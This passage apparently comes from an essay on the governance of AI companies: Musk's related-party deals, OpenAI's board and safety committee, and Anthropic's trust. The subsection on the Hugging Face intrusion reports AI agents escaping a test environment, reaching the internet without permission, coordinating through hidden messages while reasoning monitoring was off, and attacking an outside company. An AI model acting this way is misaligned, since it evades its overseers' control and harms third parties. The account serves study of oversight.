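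Like Musk, Antonio Gracias had an interest in the xAI deal. He has been a SpaceX director since 2010 and runs the investment firm Valor. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, discloses that xAI's subsidiaries lease computing equipment from Valor under three agreements worth a total of $20.2 billion, with payments guaranteed by SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries. Unless Gracias stood aside, the unanimous vote to buy xAI included a director whose firm was one of xAI's largest suppliers. The terms may be fair, but SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing such deals only when it listed. According to the prospectus, SpaceX also expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes, which would let it use the exemptions for controlled companies, and it put Gracias on the committee for pay and board nominations.

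Musk's next proposed deal, a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, has had a more careful process. In October 2026 he disclosed that each company had formed a special committee to consider it, and said he could not join their discussions because of his conflict. Two SpaceX directors and three Tesla directors lead the talks, and they had announced no agreement by late November, according to Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. All five have long-standing ties to Musk, though the companies judged them financially disinterested, according to Minval Politika's summary of Financial Times reporting, *SpaceX и Tesla*. One person close to the talks thought it naive to imagine such a deal happening without him.

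Tesla shareholders would also have to approve the merger. Musk said this would take half of all Tesla's shares (International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* lists all the approvals). That is stricter than requiring a majority of votes cast, because shares that aren't voted still count toward the total. But if Musk can vote his own stake of nearly 20%, he needs only about three-eighths of the other shares.

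Each deal puts Musk on both sides, but Tesla and SpaceX now have public shareholders who can sue, whereas SpaceX and xAI were private when they merged. Tesla has also been sued over an earlier deal. In 2016 it bought SolarCity, a struggling solar company in which Musk owned about 22%, without using an independent committee. The courts eventually found the deal fair after years of litigation, during which Tesla's directors paid $60 million to settle, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Public Endorsement Of SpaceX-Tesla Merger Worries Insiders*. Past lawsuits seem to have led these companies to use independent committees when they expect to be sued again.

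Some of Musk's alleged conflicts involve no contract. In 2024 Tesla shareholders sued him, alleging that he moved staff to xAI and sent thousands of AI chips meant for Tesla to X (Euronews, *Tesla shareholders sue Musk for diverting resources to xAI*, 2024). If the allegations are true, Tesla lost valuable staff and chips without signing anything its board could have rejected. In that case Tesla was the victim and its shareholders could complain, but in a safety conflict the company and its shareholders may both gain.

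### When the company gains and outsiders lose

Suppose a developer worth $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's reported valuation in November 2026, can release a model now or test it for another three months. Releasing it now would add $2 billion to the company's value, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the untested model will cause $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release is a net loss for society. Shareholders would still gain on average, because they can lose no more than $1.25 trillion even if lawsuits over the harm bankrupt the company. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss costs them $1.25 billion, which leaves an expected gain of $750 million.

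A rule on insider deals would not apply to this decision, because the developer is selling a service to ordinary customers, not dealing with an insider. Directors or employees with shares stand to gain, but so does every other shareholder. Even in a PBC, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

The usual approvers would be little help even if the rule did apply. A vote by the other shareholders protects them from an insider who wants their money, but in a safety conflict they share the insider's interests, and the people at risk have no vote.

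A board can also compare a supply contract with quotes from other suppliers, but the public's consent to a risk has no market price. The decision to release a model depends on the probability of disaster, which experts may disagree about by a factor of ten or more. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $500 million and the release looks worthwhile. A developer that wants to release the model can choose the lower estimate in good faith.

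Finally, a court can order an insider to repay $300,000, but it cannot reverse a death or recall copies of a model after the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Even in the dispute over Musk's pay at Tesla, the courts could not put everyone back where they started, and a catastrophe would be far harder to undo.

People harmed by a product have other legal protection. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data and child protection. The subjects of their subpoena included the company's treatment of minors and its models' tendency to flatter users (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). Officials can therefore act for outsiders without proving that anyone at the company treated the company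 unfairly. But this inquiry concerned products already in use, and an inquiry at that stage comes too late if the first serious harm is irreversible.

Transaction-level rules do reach one cause of safety conflicts, executives' pay. In March 2026 SpaceX granted Musk about 302 million restricted shares, worth some $41 billion at the expected listing price of $135. He earns them if he keeps working there, the company's market value reaches a series of targets, and it builds data centres in space with a huge amount of computing power. No condition concerns the safety of its AI. A board must approve an award like this and could add a safety condition, but the existing rules do not require one, because their test is whether the award is fair to the company.

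### Making the release itself the trigger

These objections show that existing rules on insider deals do not cover a dangerous release, but lawmakers might still be able to write a similar rule that does. A release is a discrete decision with a date and somebody who authorises it, and the developer can hold it back until somebody else agrees. The same is true of starting a large training run or giving outsiders early access to a model. A rule could apply to any of these decisions, whether or not an insider has a contract at stake.

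The other four parts would have to change. The developer would disclose its test results instead of a financial interest, and the approver would need to have no stake in the developer's success. The standard would be a limit on risk instead of a fair price. Since compensation might come too late, the main remedy would be the power to delay a release, with penalties for anyone who proceeded without approval. Designs for such an approver vary widely, but none requires a market price or a vote by the victims.

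Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, according to a New Yorker article that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the release, and one director heard about it from an employee after a meeting. The case shows that a rule can make a release the trigger for a review, but this rule achieved little because the release went ahead anyway and Altman did not tell the board.

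A developer could also get round the rule by calling a new model an update, or by releasing it in small steps that each fall below the threshold. A model may also be dangerous before release, if it helps staff with risky work or escapes from a test. Triggering the rule earlier would catch more of these cases but also stop more harmless work.

A rule on releases would also lose the main advantage of transaction-level rules, that they seldom apply. A leading AI developer makes risky decisions all the time, and nearly all of them affect the value of its shares. Whoever approves them would need technical staff, regular access to the company's systems and enough experience to recognise a misleading test result. A panel formed from scratch for each release would have none of these, so the rule would soon need a permanent body to apply it.

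### Directors who answer to shareholders

Independent directors have advantages over a rule that applies only on the day of release. They can at any time ask about a training run, demand more tests or vote to dismiss a chief executive who hides the results. They may also find it easier to listen to worried employees, because their careers do not depend on the launch.

But Velikonja's objection to mandates fully applies here, because a director paid mostly in shares may profit from the early release as much as the chief executive does. If independence must be judged against the particular conflict, as Rodrigues argues, that director is not independent for this decision. Taking away the shares would help, but directors of an ordinary company must still serve its interests, and shareholders can vote them out.

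Altman's lack of direct shares in OpenAI makes self-dealing more tempting, because he does not share directly in the company's losses, but it should make a hasty release less tempting, because he does not share directly in the gains either. The second effect is probably weaker than it looks, since faster growth in AI may increase demand for the power that Helion hopes to sell.

Loyalty to shareholders gives the public some protection. If releasing the model early would add only $1 billion to the company's value, a director who cared only about shareholders should refuse, because the shareholders' expected loss is $1.25 billion. Stricter liability and better information about risks would make directors refuse more often. But if early release would add $2 billion, the same director should approve it, however honest and independent of management they are. The public would still face $5 billion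 of expected harm, and only a director who had a duty to the people at risk, or whom someone else had appointed to protect them, would have a reason to vote no.

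## OpenAI's safety committee as a test of board independence

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. When it later set up a business to raise money, the charity's board kept control. The directors owed their loyalty to the mission, not to investors, and the outside directors held no shares in the business. In principle, they were well placed to refuse a profitable decision that endangered the public.

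### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Fortune (2023) quoted their statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat the same day, resigned as president in protest. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, soon tried to rehire Altman.

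The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). In the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff afterwards, Altman thanked Microsoft, a major investor, for being ready to welcome them all if the talks failed. If the staff had gone, the directors would have controlled a charity with hardly anyone to build or study AI.

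Altman returned within days. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept a seat. Bret Taylor became chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

Directors of an ordinary company can appeal to its shareholders in a dispute over the chief executive. OpenAI's directors were responsible to humanity as a whole, which had no vote and no role in the company. Because they were independent of both managers and investors, they had few allies when both groups wanted Altman back.

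The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted within its powers and had described its reasons accurately. The directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. But they had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him.

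Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. OODA Loop (2024) reported that OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have to trust a summary from people with an interest in the settlement lasting. Still, their summary does not fully vindicate Altman, since they accept the old board's account of its reasons.

If the review is right about why the board dismissed Altman, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous release, so the dismissal is poor evidence on whether independent directors would stop one. It is better evidence on what directors need besides independence. Before the dismissal, they had trouble learning about Altman's outside investments and the early release of ChatGPT in India. A fuller inquiry might have given them evidence that could persuade the staff. After the review, Altman rejoined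 the board along with three new directors, and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees to report problems.

### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees also served on it (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose safety practices they were judging. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days.

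That review led to changes in the committee's membership and powers. Altman left in September 2024, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee, along with the full board, would have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

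Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, an internal advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. The safety committee can overrule that decision, but it relies heavily on what company leaders tell it about the tests.

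### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the charity from the business. The charity would have kept a minority shareholding and made grants for health care, education and science, but it would have had no special say over AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI as a charity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

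The two officials negotiated for about a year. On 28 October 2025 they let OpenAI turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), but the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The table lists the main terms on boards and safety in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What the term leaves open |
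|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as "safety and security issues" |
| Releases | The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds | How much risk is too much |
| Committee chair | A Foundation director who is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers | Whether the other members sit on both boards |
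| Second separate director | Within a year, one more director serves only on the Foundation's board | How that person is chosen |
| Company board | A majority of directors are independent and none of these is an employee | The company's own board judges who is independent |
| Company committees | Only independent directors sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance | The same judgement about who is independent |

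The most unusual term bars OpenAI's directors from counting gains in the company's value when they make safety decisions. If an early release would add $2 billion to that value but cause $5 billion of expected harm to other people, the directors may not count the $2 billion. They should refuse unless the release would do the public enough good to outweigh the harm.

Even so, the Foundation has a large financial interest in the company. It received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That $2 billion gain would therefore give the Foundation about $500 million for charity. The memorandum forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, but a director could justify counting this money because it would serve the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)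 warns that the warrant may bias the committee towards speed. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers who opposed the original plan but regard the final agreement as much better.

The committee is a standing independent body whose approval is also required for particular decisions. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has published neither this contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer said the committee can arguably decide for itself what counts as a safety issue. That would make it very powerful, but if the company disagreed, it could cite documents the public has never seen.

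Investors also have some power over the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation chooses the replacements, and its large holding makes such a vote harder to win, but a director who keeps voting against profitable releases still has some reason to fear removal.

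### Two formal delays

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that other releases had been delayed because it asked for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. In a later report, Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but adds that outsiders know little about when or why the committee used its powers.

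Few studies of boards have evidence this direct. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much to them. Kolter chairs the committee and has an interest in presenting it as effective, although he was testifying under oath. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the length of each delay and the reason for it.

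### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. As company directors, they may weigh shareholders' returns when they discuss prices or advertising, but they must disregard those returns when they discuss safety. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors on their separate duties. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, doubts that the separation is easy to maintain, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

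The overlap also lets directors learn about the company's plans early, because they attend its board meetings. Taiwan's independent directors, by contrast, often heard nothing about the deals they were supposed to check. But Kolter gets much of the same information without a duty to investors, because he has the right to attend the company's board meetings and see the same papers. Extending that right to every member of the committee would greatly weaken the case for overlapping seats.

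Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, runs Poe, which 80,000 Hours describes as a major customer of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he owns shares in Cerebras, a supplier that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

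On Rodrigues's view, a director with one of these ties could be independent on Altman's pay but not on safety, though none of the ties proves that a director has voted badly. A customer may want the newest model as soon as possible, and a supplier's shareholder gains if OpenAI keeps expanding. OpenAI plainly satisfies the ban on employees among the independent majority, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. Whether it satisfies the rest of the test depends on its board's judgements about its own members, which the board has not explained. By September 2026, OpenAI had also not publicly confirmed that the three independent committees existed or who sat on them.

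### Part-time directors without a known staff

The safety committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking but had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than critics think, but it is still an odd way to describe a charity whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

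Under the memorandum, the company must lend the Foundation the employees and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The directors could use this power now to give the committee a technical team. But borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would also need some staff of its own.

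The OpenAI Foundation holds that the arrangement works as the two attorneys general intended. It describes the committee as governing safety and security across all of OpenAI, including the company, and credits the attorneys general with strengthening that framework.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About two months earlier, while OpenAI was training some of the models, they had found a way to reach the internet without permission. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began leaving messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages in May but did not understand what they meant.

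Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, lists several later chances to stop the testing. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that halting it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack publicly.

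The committee's best-known power, which is over model releases, did not apply here because the harm came from a test. Its authority also covers model development, so it could presumably have ordered stronger isolation or a halt to the tests. It would have needed to know about the earlier escapes, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them.

The directors cannot fairly be blamed for missing a warning that the company's own specialists misread in May. By early July the problem was more obvious, and a committee with a few full-time staff reading incident reports might have asked why the tests were resuming. A rule requiring the company to report every escape to the committee before restarting a test would be even simpler, and neither remedy requires more independent directors.

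OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It said it would isolate its tests better and spend more on catching misbehaving models, and it put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation. In September it also paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This shows that OpenAI can accept a delay that hurts it competitively, but it is less clear whether the committee had to insist on the pause.

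### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

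Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's condition is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the not-for-profit. If "current" means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, an existing director should have given up a seat on the company's board. If it means anyone on the Foundation's board at the end of the year, Christiano qualifies. The second reading fits the condition's purpose better, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, which dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, accepts that it met the requirement.

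Christiano is also unusually willing to criticize the industry. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He resembles Hill and Nili's "contrarian" director, and the Foundation says it wants people who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

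He can't outvote the other directors, though. If the committee's other members are the same as in late 2025, three of its five members still sit on the company's board, as do nine of the Foundation board's eleven members. The directors who chose him presumably also decide whether he stays, and Bebchuk and Hamdani think this tie undermines independent directors. His main influence may come from his expertise and the attention his resignation would attract. He asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, not by his presence on the board.

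### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say their contacts with outside experts were part of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group, in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, writes that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

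The letter gives only their side, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss people over confidential information. But the letter matters to the committee whoever was right, because safety researchers are among the few people who can tell independent directors when management's account is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues report that their dismissal has made former coworkers afraid to speak. If so, the committee could hear less about the next escape even if it keeps every power in the memorandum.

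They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI acted on the first request in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organizations can see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

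The assessors may help the committee more than another independent director would. They have the time and technical skill that part-time directors lack, and the committee could compare their reports with management's briefings. But the company controls their access, so their independence also needs protection, for example by letting the committee choose them and receive their findings first.

### Who can enforce the agreement

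The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wanted the first one to cover what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, when it had delayed models, and what staff it had. The restructuring was a year old in late October 2026, but no such report appeared to be public by early December. The memorandum doesn't set an exact date, so OpenAI may argue that it still has time.

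Shareholders could in theory sue if the company's directors ignored the mission. Whitmer knows of no reported case of such a suit at any PBC, but he thinks the explicit rule on safety decisions improves the odds. While OpenAI is unlisted, shareholders need to hold 2% of its stock, worth about $25 billion, to sue. The Foundation owns more than enough, but nine of its eleven directors are also directors of the company and would in effect be suing themselves.

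The attorneys general have unusually good access for officials overseeing a charity. Senior company executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's staff every quarter, and directors from one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to major changes, such as a new owner or mission. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

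On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It has a point about the industry, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems.

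Bonta brought the case under California's laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, which also apply to companies that no charity controls, so he does not have to prove that any director broke the memorandum or put shareholders first. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, though OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the court orders fuller disclosure, the public may learn what the committee knew when the tests resumed on 7 July.

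## Anthropic's trust and founder control at other AI companies

OpenAI's directors owe their seats to a foundation that owns about a quarter of the company. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a similar power to people who own none of it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders control most other shareholder votes. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

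### Five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out from the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
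| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. Two of them are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chair of the board. Anthropic had not named the third as of September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

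A majority of the founders decides how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so any four of them can settle a general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders.

Founders leave Founder LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, and they can lose their place for misconduct or another "cause". But their voting power has no expiry date and starts to lapse only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, according to a Reuters report on KSL, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the board each year.

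Anthropic's first confidential draft of the prospectus left control with the trust, and the founders' voting share appeared only in a later draft, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). By then, sales of stock to investors had reduced the founders' combined stake to a small minority. Dario Amodei reportedly owns about 2% of the company, and the other founders have similar holdings. Together they hold roughly 14% of the stock but more than half the general vote. A founder who owned the supplier in the $1.2 million contract would bear only about $6,000 of Anthropic's $300,000 loss.

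### Who picks the trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and intends it to have five trustees, with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

The sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' original influence should fade as the first trustees leave, as Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson already have. But the company still has a say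 in who replaces them and, as in a charity without members, no outside group does.

Trustees are barred from holding a financial stake in Anthropic, so they would gain nothing from an early release that made the company more valuable. This partly answers Velikonja's objection to directors paid in shares. The directors the trustees elect may be less detached, because they can own Anthropic's stock.

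### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only elect directors who might do so. The trust's directors hold four of the seven board seats, so they could dismiss Amodei over the other three directors' opposition, but only if all four agreed.

Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company's charter sets additional approval requirements for one of those four seats. The trust may therefore need someone else's agreement to choose a majority of the board.

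The trust also does not normally decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks from its AI, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that they defer to the board.

The one exception applies when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. In that case both the board and the trust must approve the company's report on the risks. An outside check is sensible here because any developer in a race can argue that its rivals would do the same thing anyway. But managers who argue that their own safeguards are good enough do not need the trust's approval. The requirement is also part of a company policy,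 which Anthropic weakened in February 2026 by removing a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures.

The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan should know a lot about withholding a profitable product until tests show that it is safe. But he also runs Novartis, so the committee depends on Anthropic's staff, and OpenAI's committee depends on OpenAI's staff for much the same reason. OpenAI has publicly given its committee the power to halt a release, whereas Sharma mentions only oversight in describing Anthropic's filing.

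Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that they must hold at least 10% of the voting shares (not counting the founders' special share or any that trustees own) for a year before suing and until the case ends. At Anthropic's valuation, a 10% stake would be worth on the order of $100 billion. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement, but all are parties to the arrangement.

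Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders who together own as little as $2 million of its stock can sue the board for neglecting the company's public purpose, although they would probably lose.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

According to thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker stresses that any change to the structure would be difficult because several groups must agree to it.

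The trust was open to challenge even before the founders had their special share. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a "kill switch" in an earlier version of the structure that let a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen.

OpenAI's employees got Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a formal vote. Many of them know more about AI safety than the trustees do, and they might refuse to support founders who wanted something reckless. But their wealth, like the founders', depends heavily on the company's value.

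The founders have reduced their personal interest by pledging 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity. If an early release added $2 billion to the company's value, a founder with 2% would gain $40 million, keep $8 million and give $32 million to charity. The gain to charity might still tempt a generous founder. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem with its 26% stake.

### The president's seat on the nominating committee

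The trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it can skip some independence requirements. It has skipped only the one for its nominating and corporate governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and compensation committees.

This exemption is usually defended on the ground that a controlling owner has money at stake, which is not true of the trustees. Anthropic created the trust to check commercial pressure, but the trust's power allowed the company to put a senior manager on the committee that helps choose directors. The practical damage is probably small because the trust elects four directors itself. Amodei's seat matters more for the other three, whose election the founders already control.

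The trust may be more useful against ordinary self-dealing than against safety conflicts. If a founder owned the supplier in the $1.2 million contract, the two disinterested directors needed to approve the deal under SB 21 could be directors the trust elected. That is close to what Bebchuk and Hamdani want, except that trustees with no shares have less reason than investors to care about losing $300,000. As a large listed company, Anthropic must also disclose such deals and describe how it reviews them.

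Pay is a more immediate conflict. In 2025, Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million, mostly in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million. An independent compensation committee is a real protection here because they are siblings who run the company and sit on its board.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also among its largest suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that Anthropic must spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. Both companies receive Class N shares, which have no general votes, so they cannot use their stakes to choose the directors who approve these contracts. They could still get good terms because few other suppliers can provide so much computing power.

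### Trustees who do too little or too much

In its prospectus, Anthropic defends the founders' votes by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It tells investors that it may put the mission ahead of their returns. As examples of restraint, it cites limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. These choices suggest that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up revenue, but they are not evidence about the trust, because nothing suggests that the trustees had to insist on them.

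After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at his company. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Fried and Reiter largely agree, because they think people in the trustees' position can do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. A year later, Unilever gave the Israeli company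 the permanent right to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where about 700 of 770 employees threatened to quit and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. In their view, a kill switch discourages trustees from starting a fight they would lose and lets investors remove trustees who start one anyway.

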